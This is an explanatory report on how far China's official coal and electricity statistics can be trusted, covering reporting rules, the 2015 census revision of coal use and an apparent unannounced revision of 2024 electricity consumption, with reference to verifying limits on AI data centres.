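# The credibility of China's official energy and electricity statistics

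## How China counts its coal and electricity

China's government reports every month how much electricity farms, factories, services and households used, and its yearbooks show how many tonnes of coal the country mined, imported and burned. Climate researchers need the coal figures to estimate carbon emissions, and economists use the electricity figures to check on economic growth. Both groups have argued for decades about how far to trust the figures. In *China's Energy Statistics*, an early review from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Sinton treated them as "a starting point for analysis" and wanted a stated range of uncertainty with any conclusion.

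The same figures bear on the newer question of how to verify any agreement by China to limit AI development. AI systems are trained and run in data centres, whose specialised chips use so much power that several proposals would monitor AI through electricity use. Whether China's published figures could show that no large undeclared data centre was running depends on who measures what, and on what people mean when they call the figures unreliable.

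### Units

A gigawatt (GW) measures how fast a site draws electricity, and a terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a billion kilowatt-hours, measures how much it uses over a period. A data centre that draws 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh. Chinese releases give the amount used. The government's National Energy Administration (NEA) publishes the monthly electricity figures. Its November release, *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), put total electricity consumption from January to October at 8,944.2 TWh. Internet data services, the category closest to commercial data centres, used 89.2 TWh of that.

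Coal is counted both in tonnes and in tonnes of coal equivalent (tce), because a tonne of good coal gives far more heat than a tonne of poor coal. One tce is a fixed quantity of energy, 29.27 gigajoules. By the standard factors of China's National Bureau of Statistics (NBS), 1,000 tonnes of ordinary bituminous coal make about 714 tce, and 1,000 tonnes of lignite only about 429. The choice of unit can change the reported trend. The NBS first announced that coal consumption fell by 2.9 per cent in 2014, measured by weight. Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew, in *Uncertainties around reductions in China's coal use and CO2 emissions*, pointed out that the later figures in energy units, which also include coke and other coal products, showed no fall.

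The NBS's balance tables convert electricity into coal equivalent in two ways, with a column for each. One uses the electricity's own heat content, which makes a kilowatt-hour equal to 0.1229 kg of standard coal. The other uses the fuel a power station burns to generate it, which is about 0.31 kg if the station turns 40 per cent of the fuel's heat into power. At that efficiency, a coal station supplying a 1 GW data centre burns about 3.8 million tonnes of ordinary bituminous coal a year.

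### Who reports to whom

The NBS's *能源统计报表制度* (2024), the reporting rules for energy statistics, specifies which firms and agencies file which forms, and when.

| Who files | What | With whom | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger industrial firms | Purchases, use and stocks of each fuel | NBS online platform; provincial bureau checks | Monthly |
| Service, trade, property and construction firms using 10,000 tce a year or more | Use of each fuel | NBS online platform; provincial bureau checks | Quarterly |
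| Small producers of coal, gas and thermal power | Output | NBS, online | Once a year |
| State Grid, the largest grid company | Electricity generated | NBS | Every five days, and monthly |
| China Electricity Council (CEC), the power industry's association | Generation by province and source; flows between provinces | NBS | Monthly |
| Local power companies and associations | Total electricity consumption | Provincial bureau, which passes it to the NBS | Monthly |
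| Provincial statistics bureaus | The province's energy balance | NBS | Yearly |

Large firms have filed their statistics online since 2012. *Power of Internet*, a report in the Shanghai newspaper SHINE, said more than 600,000 firms would send their data straight to national or nationally approved data centres, bypassing the offices between them and the NBS. Wen (2016), then head of the NBS's energy department, reported in *Energy End-Use and Energy Efficiency Statistics in China* that the monthly energy survey covered 380,000 industrial firms, which accounted for 90 per cent of industrial energy use. Only 1,200 firms outside industry filed the quarterly form. The platform records every submission and change. It also fills in the previous year's figure automatically, and neither the firm nor the local office may normally alter it, which makes it harder to fake growth by lowering the base.

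Provincial bureaus still have considerable influence. They check and accept firms' returns, and the NBS lets each bureau choose its own survey methods for the annual energy balance, a table that compares a province's supply of each fuel with its uses. Under the 2025–26 system, summarized in the NBS's *能源统计调查制度主要内容*, the provinces continue to compile their balances and the NBS reviews them.

At 0.1229 kg of coal equivalent per kilowatt-hour, the 10,000 tce threshold for service firms is about 81 million kilowatt-hours a year, or a steady draw of a little over 9 megawatts. A data-centre operator that uses this much should therefore file its own return, provided it also counts as a "larger" service firm. Outsiders would not see the return, because the Statistics Law requires statisticians to keep state and commercial secrets, and the public gets only totals.

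Electricity data take a shorter path because the seller meters the electricity. Two companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, run most of the network. The Shanghai finance bureau's *电网企业名单*, a list of grid companies, also names fifteen local independents, including Inner Mongolia's. Under the NEA's *能源行业监测统计调查制度* (2018), the rules for its own monitoring survey, the two big grids report to the NEA daily and monthly. The independents are not among the listed respondents, so their figures presumably arrive by another route, possibly the CEC's monthly survey of electricity use, which according to Wen covers every sector and all households. The NBS gets electricity data from State Grid, the CEC and the provincial bureaus. Much of this data comes from the same meter readings, so agreement among the sources is good protection against clerical errors but much weaker protection against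 deliberate omissions.

### Small firms and the economic census

The statistics are weakest for small firms. *Understanding Energy Intensity Data in China* (Wang and Chandler, 2011) reports that the NBS then used spot checks to cover small industrial firms, caterers and households, sampling perhaps one home in 10,000. Under the current rules, the bureau still estimates part of the total by proportion. To calculate a province's quarterly industrial energy use, it divides the amount larger firms report by their share of industrial use in the previous year's energy balance. If larger firms used 90 million tce and their share last year was 90 per cent, the bureau estimates 100 million for all industry. But if smaller firms, such as brickworks and coal washers, have since grown to 15 per cent of the total, the true figure is nearly 106 million, and the calculation can't detect the difference.

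Every few years an economic census corrects this drift. Census takers visit every business in industry and services, including those too small for the regular surveys. China has held five, for the years 2004, 2008, 2013, 2018 and 2023. The latest counted 33.27 million legal entities, 52.7 per cent more than at the end of 2018, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *The Fifth National Economic Census Achieved Major Outcomes*. With growth on that scale, a sampling list can quickly become outdated. The bureau's own follow-up check put the error rate for the census as a whole at 4.7 per thousand, which doesn't measure the accuracy of its coal data.

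After a census, the NBS also revises its figures for earlier years, but it does so by extrapolation because each census collects data for only one year, as Korsbakken and colleagues note. According to Wang and Chandler, the first census raised reported energy use in 2000 by 6.3 per cent, and the second raised it by another 5.3 per cent. After these revisions, the statistics no longer showed the fall in energy use that they had previously shown for the late 1990s. Wang and Chandler knew of no public explanation for the second revision. Nearly all of the change was in coal. The second census added 5.5 per cent to coal use in 2007 and 0.2 per cent to petroleum use, and left hydroelectric and nuclear output unchanged. The third, whose results reached the energy tables in 2015, raised coal use by more than twice as much.

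### Checking supply against use

Statisticians can estimate a country's coal use without surveying users by adding net imports to production and subtracting the coal that went into storage. This estimate is called apparent consumption. The statistical difference is the gap between apparent consumption and the use that consumers report.

In a hypothetical country, mines produce 900 million tonnes of coal in a year. Traders import 120 million and export 20 million, and stockpiles at ports and power stations grow by 50 million. Apparent consumption is 900 + 120 − 20 − 50, or 950 million tonnes. The firms and households that burn coal report using 900 million, which leaves a statistical difference of 50 million.

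The difference of 50 million tonnes does not show which side is wrong. Small kilns outside the survey may have burned the coal, the mines may have overstated their output, or the stock figures may be poor. A difference of zero would not prove much by itself either. If an unlicensed mine sells 30 million tonnes to kilns that nobody surveys, the coal is missing from both the supply and consumption figures, and the accounts still balance.

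In the figures that Korsbakken and colleagues examined, China's apparent coal consumption for 2012 exceeded its reported consumption by 274 million tonnes, or 7.8 per cent. That gap was larger than most countries' entire coal use. After the NBS revised its accounts with the third census, the gap for 2013 was 0.1 per cent. A 1 GW data centre would need 3.8 million tonnes of coal on the assumption above, about a seventieth of the 2012 gap, and one running on hydropower would need none. Coal accounts are therefore unsuitable for detecting a data centre, even when everyone reports honestly. Electricity accounts are better suited because grids store little electricity, so what generators send out has to match what users take plus the losses on the way.

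### Four faults

People who call Chinese energy figures unreliable may have any of four faults in mind, and evidence of one is poor evidence of another.

*Incomplete coverage* means that the collectors never reach some producers or users. When experts began to doubt the coal figures in 2001, most of them assumed that small mines were hiding their output. Wang and Chandler instead attribute the missing output to an honest mistake by local statistics bureaus, which assumed without checking that the small mines had closed as the government had ordered. Small firms still produced 31 per cent of China's coal in 2009, and many of them had no records or staff able to fill in a return, according to *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2012). Since then the NBS has given small producers a yearly output form, which is close to what Wang and Chandler had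 asked for. The rules for the provincial energy balances explicitly leave out the armed forces. The form for total electricity consumption has no such exception and covers every unit that uses power.

*Inconsistent definitions* can produce two correct figures that disagree. In 2023 a member of the public noticed that the official monthly release put China's 2022 crude oil output at 204.67 million tonnes, while the provincial figures added up to 204.72 million, and traced the difference to Jilin province. The NBS (2023) replied that the release covered larger firms and the provincial data covered all firms. Energy totals also differ because national figures are based mainly on supply and provincial figures mainly on consumption, as the NBS (2023) explained in answer to another enquiry. The national total is therefore not calculated by adding up the provincial totals. A company with subsidiaries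 in two regions may also report to both. The notes to the statistics often explain such discrepancies.

*Falsification by local officials* can push energy figures up or down, depending on the motive. Guan and colleagues argue that local governments, whose superiors judged them by economic growth, overstated output and then reported enough energy use to match. From 2006, a national target to cut energy use per unit of GDP by 20 per cent gave officials a reason to understate energy use. Guan and colleagues' evidence is indirect. The provincial figures for GDP and coal add up to more than the national ones, but double counting would also produce that gap. Wang and Chandler, writing a year earlier, knew of no reported case of outright manipulation in the provinces' GDP figures. Firms can also falsify their figures, with or without an official's encouragement. The law allows fines of up to 500,000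 yuan for a false return, according to the Beijing statistics bureau's *能源、水统计报表制度* (2026), which is a small sum for a large steelmaker.

*Falsification by the central state* means that Beijing publishes a national figure it knows to be wrong. This fault matters most for an agreement on AI, but the history of the coal statistics provides the least evidence about it. A census can correct gaps in coverage, a footnote can clarify a definition, and the central government has its own reasons to catch provinces that mislead it, but nobody inside the system is responsible for catching the central government.

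Some figures would be harder to falsify than others. To remove a 1 GW data centre from total electricity consumption, officials would have to cut 8.76 TWh a year from the sales that grid companies report. They would also have to cut the same amount, plus losses, from the generation figures that State Grid files every five days and the CEC gathers from every power producer, or leave an unexplained gap. They could instead keep the total unchanged and move the 8.76 TWh from internet data services to, say, chemicals by changing two lines in one table.

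## The 2015 revision of coal consumption

In 2015 the NBS raised its figures for China's coal use in nearly every year since 2000. The increase for 2013 was more than any country except the United States and India burned in a year. The new figures first appeared in February, according to Carbon Pulse's *China's coal use up to 17% higher than reported* (2015), with the results of the third economic census, which put coal use in 2013 about 400 to 600 million tonnes higher. In May the NBS published its *Statistical Abstract*, an early digest of the yearbook, with new figures for total energy use and coal's share of it in each year back to 2000. The Abstract gave amounts only in tonnes of coal equivalent (tce) and did not explain the changes. Mathews and Tan (2015), in *The Revision of China's Energy and Coal Consumption Data*, write that nobody abroad remarked on it.

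In September the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) compared the old and new series. Its *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015) put coal use up to 14 per cent higher by energy content in the new series, coal production up to 7 per cent higher and total energy use up to 11 per cent higher. The EIA did not have official tonnages, so its analysts used industry reports, interviews and academic papers to estimate how much heat a tonne of Chinese coal contained.

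The *China Energy Statistical Yearbook 2014* published the revised tonnages. Mathews and Tan date its release to 1 August 2015. The International Energy Agency's *Special data release with revisions for the People's Republic of China* gives September, and the EIA's analysts were still working without the yearbook's figures in the middle of that month. The New York Times reported the revision on its front page on 3 November, less than four weeks before the Paris climate conference. An AFP report the next day, *China raises coal use figures by billions of tonnes* (2015), repeated the newspaper's two main numbers, an increase of up to 17 per cent and an increase of 600 million tonnes for 2012 alone, equal to over 70 per cent of annual US coal consumption. The NBS did not immediately confirm the figures to AFP, and its website did not carry the yearbook's tables.

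### What each figure measures

Analysts soon quoted increases of 7 to 17 per cent. The figures differ in whether they measure coal by weight or by energy content, and in whether they cover the single year with the largest revision or the total for more than a decade. Dialogue Earth's *China's coal consumption and CO2 emissions* (2016), an article from CICERO, the Norwegian institute where Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew work, gives the change for 2013 by weight. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a US environmental group, published cumulative figures from the research firm Bloomberg New Energy Finance (BNEF).

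| Increase | What it measures | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 600 million tonnes (17%) | Coal, by weight | 2012 | New York Times; Mathews and Tan |
| Almost 600 million tonnes (16%) | Coal, by weight | 2013 | Dialogue Earth |
| 13.6%, to 2.81 billion tce | Coal, by energy content | 2013 | Korsbakken and colleagues |
| Up to 14% | Coal, by energy content | Most-revised year, 2000–2013 | EIA |
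| Up to 11% | All energy | Most-revised year, 2000–2013 | EIA |
| 7% | Coal, by weight | 2000–2012 together | BNEF, in NRDC |
| 11% | Coal, by energy content | 2000–2012 together | BNEF, in NRDC |
| 2.86 billion tce | Coal, by energy content | 2000–2013 together | Korsbakken and colleagues |

The NBS raised its figure for coal use in 2012 from 3.5 billion tonnes to 4.1 billion. For 2013 the increase was 16 per cent by weight but only 13.6 per cent by energy content, so the NBS must have lowered its estimate of the heat in an average tonne by about 2 per cent. The increase in total energy is smaller than the increase in coal because the NBS barely changed its oil and gas figures. Over the fourteen years it added 2.86 billion tce of coal, slightly more than all the coal China burned in 2013, but only 58.9 million tce of petroleum and 18.8 million of natural gas.

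In BNEF's cumulative figures, by contrast, the revision raised coal consumption by 11 per cent in energy terms but only 7 per cent by weight. For the earlier years, the NBS must therefore have raised its estimate of the average heat content of a tonne of coal as well as its estimate of the tonnage. Korsbakken and colleagues found that the revision raised coal energy by 12 to 14 per cent for every year from 2005, although it raised tonnage much less at the start of that period than at the end. Part of the 2015 revision was thus a recalculation of heat content, which phrases like "hidden coal" don't describe well.

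### The gap that had opened beforehand

Close readers of the yearbooks could have seen a problem before the revision. David Fridley of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told NRDC that the statistical difference for coal had grown from 55 million tonnes in 2009 to 274 million in 2012. In the revised accounts, the difference for 2013 was 6 million tonnes. Fridley thought the growing difference was one reason the NBS used the census to gather energy data at the lowest local levels. Before 2009, he said, the NBS had only estimated energy use below the county level.

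The IEA had listed the same coal in its own tables as demand with no known user. After the revision, it moved most of that coal to industry. The NBS had given it detailed new balances only for 2011 to 2013, so for a time the IEA's series used old figures up to 2010 and new ones from 2011. Treating the jump between those two years as growth would have been badly misleading. The agency planned to publish revised figures for 2000 to 2010 in the summer of 2016.

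The gap correctly indicated an error in the statistics but understated its size. Closing the 2012 gap completely would account for at most 274 million of the 600 million tonnes that the revision added to that year's consumption. The other 330 million or so had been missing from both sides of the accounts. This is consistent with the EIA's figures, in which production also rose, though by a smaller percentage than consumption. It is also consistent with BNEF's analysis, which attributes the vast majority of the newly counted coal to small illegal mines that the government had been trying to close, mostly between 2004 and 2012.

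The later narrowing of the gap is weaker evidence that the new figures are right. Statisticians can close a statistical difference by finding the missing users or by changing a method until supply and consumption agree. The CICERO article in Dialogue Earth says that outsiders cannot tell which happened, because the NBS does not publish the calculations behind its revisions.

### Missed or hidden

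According to Mathews and Tan, the NBS said it had based the new data on the 2013 census, which better captured the energy use of small and medium-sized firms. It never explained why the change was so large or reached back so far. Zheng, Shan and colleagues, in *How modifications of China's energy data affect carbon mitigation targets*, add that the NBS does not disclose how it recalculates the earlier years.

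Chinese experts who spoke to AFP found the explanation plausible. Song Guojun, an environmental economist at Renmin University, said that many coal users at county level and below had never entered the official system. Zhou Fengqi, an adviser to NRDC, said the old data had relied on incomplete provincial statistics.

The pattern by industry also points to small firms as the source of the discrepancy. Mathews and Tan calculate that chemicals, iron and steel, and non-metallic minerals (mostly cement) account for 53 per cent of the upward revision to total energy use for 2012. For coal alone, the largest change was in coal mining and washing, which made up almost a quarter of the total. Zheng and colleagues found that from 2000 to 2012 the revision added 434 million tonnes of raw coal to the chemical industry, 41 per cent more than before, and 425 million tonnes to cement. But BNEF calculated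 that the revision lowered the cumulative coal use of power stations, which are mostly large and easy to survey, by 6.3 per cent, although Mathews and Tan attribute 11 per cent of the 2012 discrepancy to electricity generation. Industry totals don't show firm size, so the case that small firms were the source is strong but circumstantial.

The small-firm explanation does not fit well with the changes to the census-year figures, which should have stayed the same if the only problem were that new firms go uncounted between censuses. The table below shows raw coal use in million tonnes after each revision of the official data, from Zheng and colleagues' inventory. The inventory's totals are lower than the 4.1 billion tonnes above because it covers only final use and coal burned for power and heat.

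| Year | Original figure | After the 2006 revision | After the 2010 revision | After the 2015 revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 967 | 1,022 | 1,107 | 1,047 |
| 2003 | 1,253 | 1,305 | 1,412 | 1,436 |
| 2004 (census year) | – | 1,495 | 1,615 | 1,644 |
| 2008 (census year) | – | – | 2,136 | 2,277 |
| 2012 | – | – | 2,669 | 2,978 |

The second census counted every firm for 2008, yet the third raised the 2008 figure by another 6.6 per cent. Either the second census also missed a good deal of coal, or the increase comes only from the NBS's extrapolation back from 2013, so the revised 2008 figure is also an estimate. The figure for 2003 rose by 183 million tonnes, or nearly 15 per cent, in three steps. The changes were almost always upward, though in this inventory the third revision cut the 2000 figure by 60 million tonnes.

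Much of the press coverage implied concealment. Fortune (2015), summarizing the New York Times, wrote that China had been under-reporting its coal use for 15 years. Mathews and Tan object that the same revision raised non-fossil energy by 15 to 22 per cent, a bigger proportional change than for coal, and that a government worried about its image would be unlikely to under-report its hydropower and wind power. Their argument is weakened by the fact that the NBS chooses the coal equivalent of a kilowatt-hour of hydropower, and a higher one would raise the non-fossil total even if the NBS had found no additional electricity.

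A better argument is that the revision hurt the government that published it. China had pledged to cut its carbon emissions per unit of GDP by 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020. In Zheng and colleagues' inventory, the revision raised energy use by about 4 per cent for 2005 and 11 per cent for 2012, which wiped out some of China's reported progress. They estimate it could delay meeting the target by two years. A central government that knew the true total and wanted to hide it had little reason to release it just before a climate conference.

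Some of the coal missed by the survey was also deliberately concealed at the local level. Owners of illegal mines hide them from the statisticians, and county offices may have had reasons not to look, particularly after 2006, when officials had energy-saving targets to meet. None of these analysts offers evidence that the NBS itself held a higher national figure and published a lower one.

The central government has since made a change that did work in its favour, redefining carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of GDP, without announcing it. In March 2026 the new five-year plan reported that China's carbon intensity had fallen by 17.7 per cent from 2020 to 2025, just short of the 18 per cent target. The yearly figures published until then added up to only 12.4 per cent. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*, calculated that the new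 figure implies emissions grew by 7 per cent over the period, while the old ones implied 14 per cent. The evident changes of scope, such as adding emissions from cement-making and leaving out fossil fuels used as chemical feedstock, explain only about half of the 730 million tonne difference. Myllyvirta could calculate this because the NBS still published how much coal, oil and gas China used.

### Levels and growth rates

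The census revisions changed the level of China's coal consumption more than its annual growth rate. Korsbakken and colleagues compared each year's growth rate from 2001 to 2013 before and after each census, which gave 32 revised growth rates. On average the revisions raised annual growth by 0.38 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.93 points. The largest revision was 4.9 points, and 11 of the 32 rates went down. Over the same period, the second census raised the level of coal energy by 5 to 10 per cent in most years and the third by 10 to 15 per cent.

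The revisions change growth rates little because the NBS tends to move neighbouring years together. Suppose the old figures show coal use rising from 100 to 104 and the NBS raises both by 13 per cent. The new figures go from 113 to 117.5, and growth is 4 per cent in either series. A constant percentage error cancels out, so only changes in the error affect growth. The levels of Chinese coal use are therefore much less reliable than the year-to-year trends, which is why the authors thought the slowdown in 2014 was real. They called their range a rough guide, since outsiders know too little about the method of revision to calculate proper confidence intervals. They left out the years up to 2000, which the unreported output of small mines had distorted. Including those years raises the standard deviation to 1.29 points.

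Small upward errors accumulate, however. In Zheng and colleagues' inventory, raw coal use grew by 141 per cent from 2000 to 2012 (7.6 per cent a year) on the figures as they stood after 2010, and by 184 per cent (9.1 per cent a year) after the 2015 revision. The rule that trends are reliable holds best from one year to the next and can fail by a wide margin over a decade.

The revision also did not settle the question people most wanted answered, whether coal use had begun to fall. When growth is close to zero, an error of less than one percentage point can change its sign. The IEA used the first figure for 2014, a 2.9 per cent fall in coal use by weight, to estimate that China's carbon dioxide emissions had dropped by about 1.5 per cent. BP used the later energy data and estimated a rise of 0.9 per cent. Two revisions later, the data showed a 0.7 per cent fall in coal energy, according to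 the CICERO article in Dialogue Earth, and CICERO estimated that total emissions had risen by 0.5 per cent.

Preliminary figures can be wrong by more than that. For 2022 the NBS reported that coal use had grown by 3.3 per cent. Myllyvirta (2023), in *Contradictory coal data clouds China's CO2 emissions 'rebound' in 2022*, compared this with the output of the industries that burn most of the coal. Coal-fired generation had grown by 0.7 per cent, while steel output had fallen by 2 per cent and cement by 11 per cent. He fitted a statistical model to each sector's past coal use and output, and used it to estimate that coal use had grown by about zero. A shift from expensive gas to coal could explain up to one percentage point of the difference. He thought the NBS might also have overlooked a fall in coal quality, as mines rushed to increase output, and so overestimated the heat content of each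 tonne. Local officials may also have under-reported coal in 2020 and 2021, when they were under pressure to meet energy targets, and then reported it more fully in 2022. If so, the error was in the earlier years, and because it changed between years, it did not cancel out and produced false growth in 2022.

### How much carbon is in the coal

While the NBS was raising its coal figures, Liu and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2015 that China's emissions were lower than previously estimated. One of them, Dabo Guan, had also led the 2012 study of provincial figures. Berlage's *Have we overestimated China's emissions?* reports that they concluded China had emitted 2.9 billion tonnes less carbon from 2000 to 2013 than earlier estimates, and that its true emissions might be about 14 per cent lower. Their estimate of the country's energy use was nevertheless about 10 per cent above the official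 figure.

Emissions from coal equal the tonnes burned multiplied by the heat in each tonne, the carbon per unit of heat, and the share of that carbon that oxidizes. International agencies had mostly used default values for the last three, because few developing countries can afford to measure their own. Guan's team sampled coal from thousands of mines and found that Chinese coal contained less heat and less carbon per tonne than the default values implied.

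Fei Teng, and then Teng and Zhu, disputed the result. They objected to the carbon content that Liu and colleagues gave for a tonne of coal, and to the assumption that it had not changed over time. The disagreement is mainly about how much heat a tonne of coal contains. Korsbakken and colleagues found that the disputed study's carbon content per unit of heat, 26.32 tonnes per terajoule, was within 0.1 per cent of the figure in China's own submission to the United Nations. The two differed on oxidation, which was 92 per cent in the study and 94.3 per cent in the submission. Measuring coal in tonnes of coal equivalent (tce) already accounts for its heat content, so most of the disagreement disappears when calculations start from tce.

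The revision of coal consumption and Liu and colleagues' correction to the carbon content of coal can therefore both be right. Korsbakken and colleagues multiplied the revised energy figures by Liu and colleagues' own factors and found that 2013 emissions were 925 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 11.2 per cent, higher than with the old energy figures. Across the widest range of carbon contents in the dispute, the increase was between 895 million and 1 billion tonnes. Liu and colleagues had taken their coal figures from apparent consumption, which was higher than reported use and so seemed the cautious choice. The NBS published its higher figures after they had submitted their paper. Their coal quality measurements provided new information about carbon content but could not correct the undercount of coal.

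### The censuses of 2018 and 2023

Fridley told NRDC in 2015 that he did not expect another surprise on the same scale, because the NBS had by then twice collected energy data below the county level. The revisions after the next census were smaller, as he expected. *Assessment to China's recent emission pattern shifts* (Yuru Guan, Shan and colleagues, 2021) compares the figures before and after this fourth census, which covered 2018. The NBS raised total energy use by 0.6 per cent for 2014 and 1.6 per cent for 2017, and coal use by 0.9 to 2.0 per cent, depending on the year. Estimated emissions rose by 0.3 per cent on average. Coal made up 73 per cent of the difference in 2017 and oil another 25 per cent.

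This time the NBS changed only the figures for 2014 to 2017 and left those from the previous census alone. The increases in total energy were larger at the end of the period than at the start, as would be expected if the list of firms was going out of date. Guan and colleagues interpret the smaller revision as a sign that the system was improving. That is the most natural reading, though a less thorough census would also have produced a small revision. The revision still altered one conclusion. If the NBS added at least 0.9 per cent to its figure for coal use in 2014 and nothing to the 2013 figure, the 0.7 per cent fall in 2014 becomes a slight rise.

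The effect of the fifth census, for 2023, is harder to establish. Census takers collected data on firms' energy production and use, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 1)*. The bureau then raised its 2023 GDP figure by 2.7 per cent (National Bureau of Statistics of China, 2024). Its *Editor's Notes* (2025) to the next yearbook list the changes since the previous edition without mentioning energy, but they also leave out the GDP revision, so the omission is weak evidence that the energy figures were not revised.

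A June 2026 article in the newspaper of the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2026) offers an indirect check. It gives coal's share of energy use in 2020 as 56.7 per cent, close to the 56.8 per cent that Guan and colleagues gave from preliminary figures before the census. The NBS evidently did not raise its 2020 figure for coal by a much larger proportion than its figures for other energy sources. This does not rule out a higher total, because a revision that raised all fuels in proportion would leave coal's share unchanged.

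The same article shows that the confusion over units persists. It puts total energy use in 2025 at 6.17 billion tce, 24.2 per cent more than in 2020, with coal's share down to 51.4 per cent. Those figures imply that coal use grew by about 2.4 per cent a year, but the article gives a rate of 3.5 per cent, presumably because it counts physical tonnes. If both rates are right, the average tonne of coal China burned in 2025 contained about 5 per cent less heat than in 2020.

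## How electricity figures differ from coal figures

The third economic census raised China's recorded coal use for 2013 by more than a tenth, apparently because it covered small firms that the regular surveys had missed. The electricity statistics already included those firms, because grid companies meter even small customers, such as brick kilns, to bill them. Errors in the coal figures are therefore weak evidence of errors in the electricity figures, which need to be tested separately.

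### Meters, bills and balance

A kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy everywhere, but the heat in a tonne of coal depends on the mine. It varies even at power stations, which weigh and test their coal. According to China Energy Portal's *2013 detailed electricity statistics*, a translation of the CEC's yearly tables, stations of 6 megawatts or more burned 1,790 million tonnes of raw coal to make electricity in 2012 and 1,858 million in 2013. The average tonne contained 0.641 tce in 2012 and 0.657 in 2013, a rise of 2.5 per cent.

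Buyers and sellers of electricity also have opposing interests in metering errors, because a meter that reads low loses the grid company money and one that reads high overcharges the customer. A county official who wants to exaggerate local industry cannot add electricity to the grid company's books unless somebody pays for it. Generators and large users now settle many contracts between themselves, and the share of total consumption traded on power markets rose from 40 per cent in 2020 to 64 per cent in 2025, according to the People's Daily. Provinces have a similar interest in accurate meters at their borders. The CEC put power sent between provinces in 2025 at 2,123.7 TWh, a fifth of national consumption (Ding, Sun and Yang 2026, *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%*).

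Supply must also match use at every moment. The large generators on a grid turn in step, and if users draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below the standard 50 cycles a second. Operators have to respond within seconds. China can store only a small share of the electricity it uses. S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026) reports more than 66 GW of pumped hydro and more than 100 GW of newer storage at the end of 2025. Running at full power for four hours, all of it would supply about 0.7 TWh, while China uses about 28 TWh a day. Coal can be stored for months, and statisticians depend on what owners report about their stockpiles.

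The operators therefore know the true load, but the need to balance supply and demand doesn't force them to publish it. The balance also gives only a total, which makes it hard to tell a 1 GW data centre from a 1 GW aluminium smelter.

### What the 2015 revision did to electricity

The CEC's yearly tables print the NBS's coal figures next to the electricity figures. The 2013 edition put that year's coal use at 2,475 million tce and electricity generation at 5,372.057 TWh. The next edition, China Energy Portal's *2014 detailed electricity statistics*, used the revised coal series, in which the 2013 figure was more than 13 per cent higher, but generation for 2013 was still 5,372.057 TWh.

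The IEA's figures are a better test than the CEC's, because the IEA rebuilt them from the new balances that the NBS sent it, while the CEC might have left its own figures unchanged whatever the census found. A Japanese reprint of the IEA's 2013 statistics gives China's electricity production in 2011 as 4,715.716 TWh, and the IEA's *Special data release* (2015) gives 4,715.761 TWh, a difference of 0.001 per cent. For 2012 the same release raised coal supply by 6 per cent and industry's direct use of coal by 38 per cent, but left electricity generation at 4,985 TWh.

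Pumped storage returns electricity that has already been counted once, so it is best to subtract it from both agencies' totals. The IEA's generation figure is then 7.5 TWh above the CEC's for 2012, but 75 TWh, or 1.4 per cent, above it for 2013, the census year. China Energy Portal's *2015 detailed electricity statistics* shows that the CEC later raised its figure for 2014 by 76 TWh, from 5,604.5 to 5,680.1 TWh. Perhaps the census found generating plants that the CEC's survey had missed, the NBS added them from 2013, and the CEC followed from 2014. This is an inference from the similar size of the 75 and 76 TWh differences. If it is right, the census added a little over 1 per cent to the electricity figure and more than 13 per cent to the coal figure.

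The small revision had a large effect on growth rates. The CEC raised its 2014 figure but not its 2013 figure, which increased growth for 2014 from 4.3 to 5.7 per cent. Growth for 2015 was then 1.05 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent if calculated from the old base. Growth rates are more reliable than levels for coal, but the reverse was true for electricity in these years. The CEC did not change the 2015 figure in its next edition, according to China Energy Portal's *2016 detailed electricity statistics (update of March 2018)* (2018).

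### Testing last year's total with this year's growth rate

An agency can also revise a figure without announcing it. Outsiders can detect this by calculating last year's total from this year's total and growth rate, then comparing the result with the total first published.

China Information News (2026), the NBS's newspaper, printed the NEA's announcement that total electricity consumption rose 5.0 per cent in 2025 to 10,368.2 TWh. This implies consumption of about 9,874 TWh in 2024, or between 9,870 and 9,879 TWh allowing for rounding in the growth rate.

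A year earlier, the NEA had announced consumption of 9.85 trillion kilowatt-hours (9,850 TWh) for 2024, as Xinhua's *China's power use up 6.8 pct in 2024* (2025) reported. A total of 9,870 TWh would not round to that figure. According to Liao (2026), in *去年全国风光发电量增长25%*, the NEA put the increase in consumption during 2025 at 516.1 TWh. Subtracting that increase from the 2025 total gives a more exact 2024 figure of 9,852.1 TWh, and growth of 5.2 per cent.

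The NEA therefore seems to have raised its 2024 total by about 22 TWh (18 to 27 TWh allowing for rounding). That is only 0.2 per cent, but it equals a constant draw of roughly 2.5 GW (2.0 to 3.1 GW). The printed announcement did not mention a revision. The NEA then used both bases within a month, the new one for the growth rate and the old one for the increase in TWh.

The electricity added to the 2024 total was business use. The China Electricity Council's *2024年电力行业经济运行报告* gave 8.36 trillion kilowatt-hours (about 8,360 TWh) for farming, industry and services together in 2024. The 2025 figures for those sectors and their growth rates imply a 2024 total of 8,375 to 8,383 TWh, at least 10 TWh more after allowing for rounding. The same calculation for households gives 1,494 TWh, which agrees with the original figure.

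The NEA's release for October 2026 contains another sign of the change. Consumption grew by 10.4 per cent in October 2025 and by 1.6 per cent in October 2026. That is an average of 5.9 per cent a year, or at most 6.0 allowing for rounding, but the release gives 6.1. The higher rate fits only if consumption in October 2024 was some 2 to 4 TWh lower than the 10.4 per cent growth rate implies. Whoever calculated it probably used the October 2024 figure as first published. For households, the same calculation gives 7.7 per cent, which matches the release.

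One harmless explanation is that the NEA may have begun to count users it had missed in 2024, and may have recalculated the 2024 figure to include them when working out growth. The NBS makes this kind of adjustment for some series, whose growth it calculates "on a comparable basis", as it notes in *The Profits of Industrial Enterprises above Designated Size*.

The 2025 figures show no similar change so far. Dividing October 2026's 870.9 TWh by 1.016 gives 857.2 TWh, the figure China Daily's *Briefly* (2025) reported for October 2025. For January to October, the implied 2025 total is 8,621 to 8,629 TWh, consistent with the 8.62 trillion kilowatt-hours in the same report.

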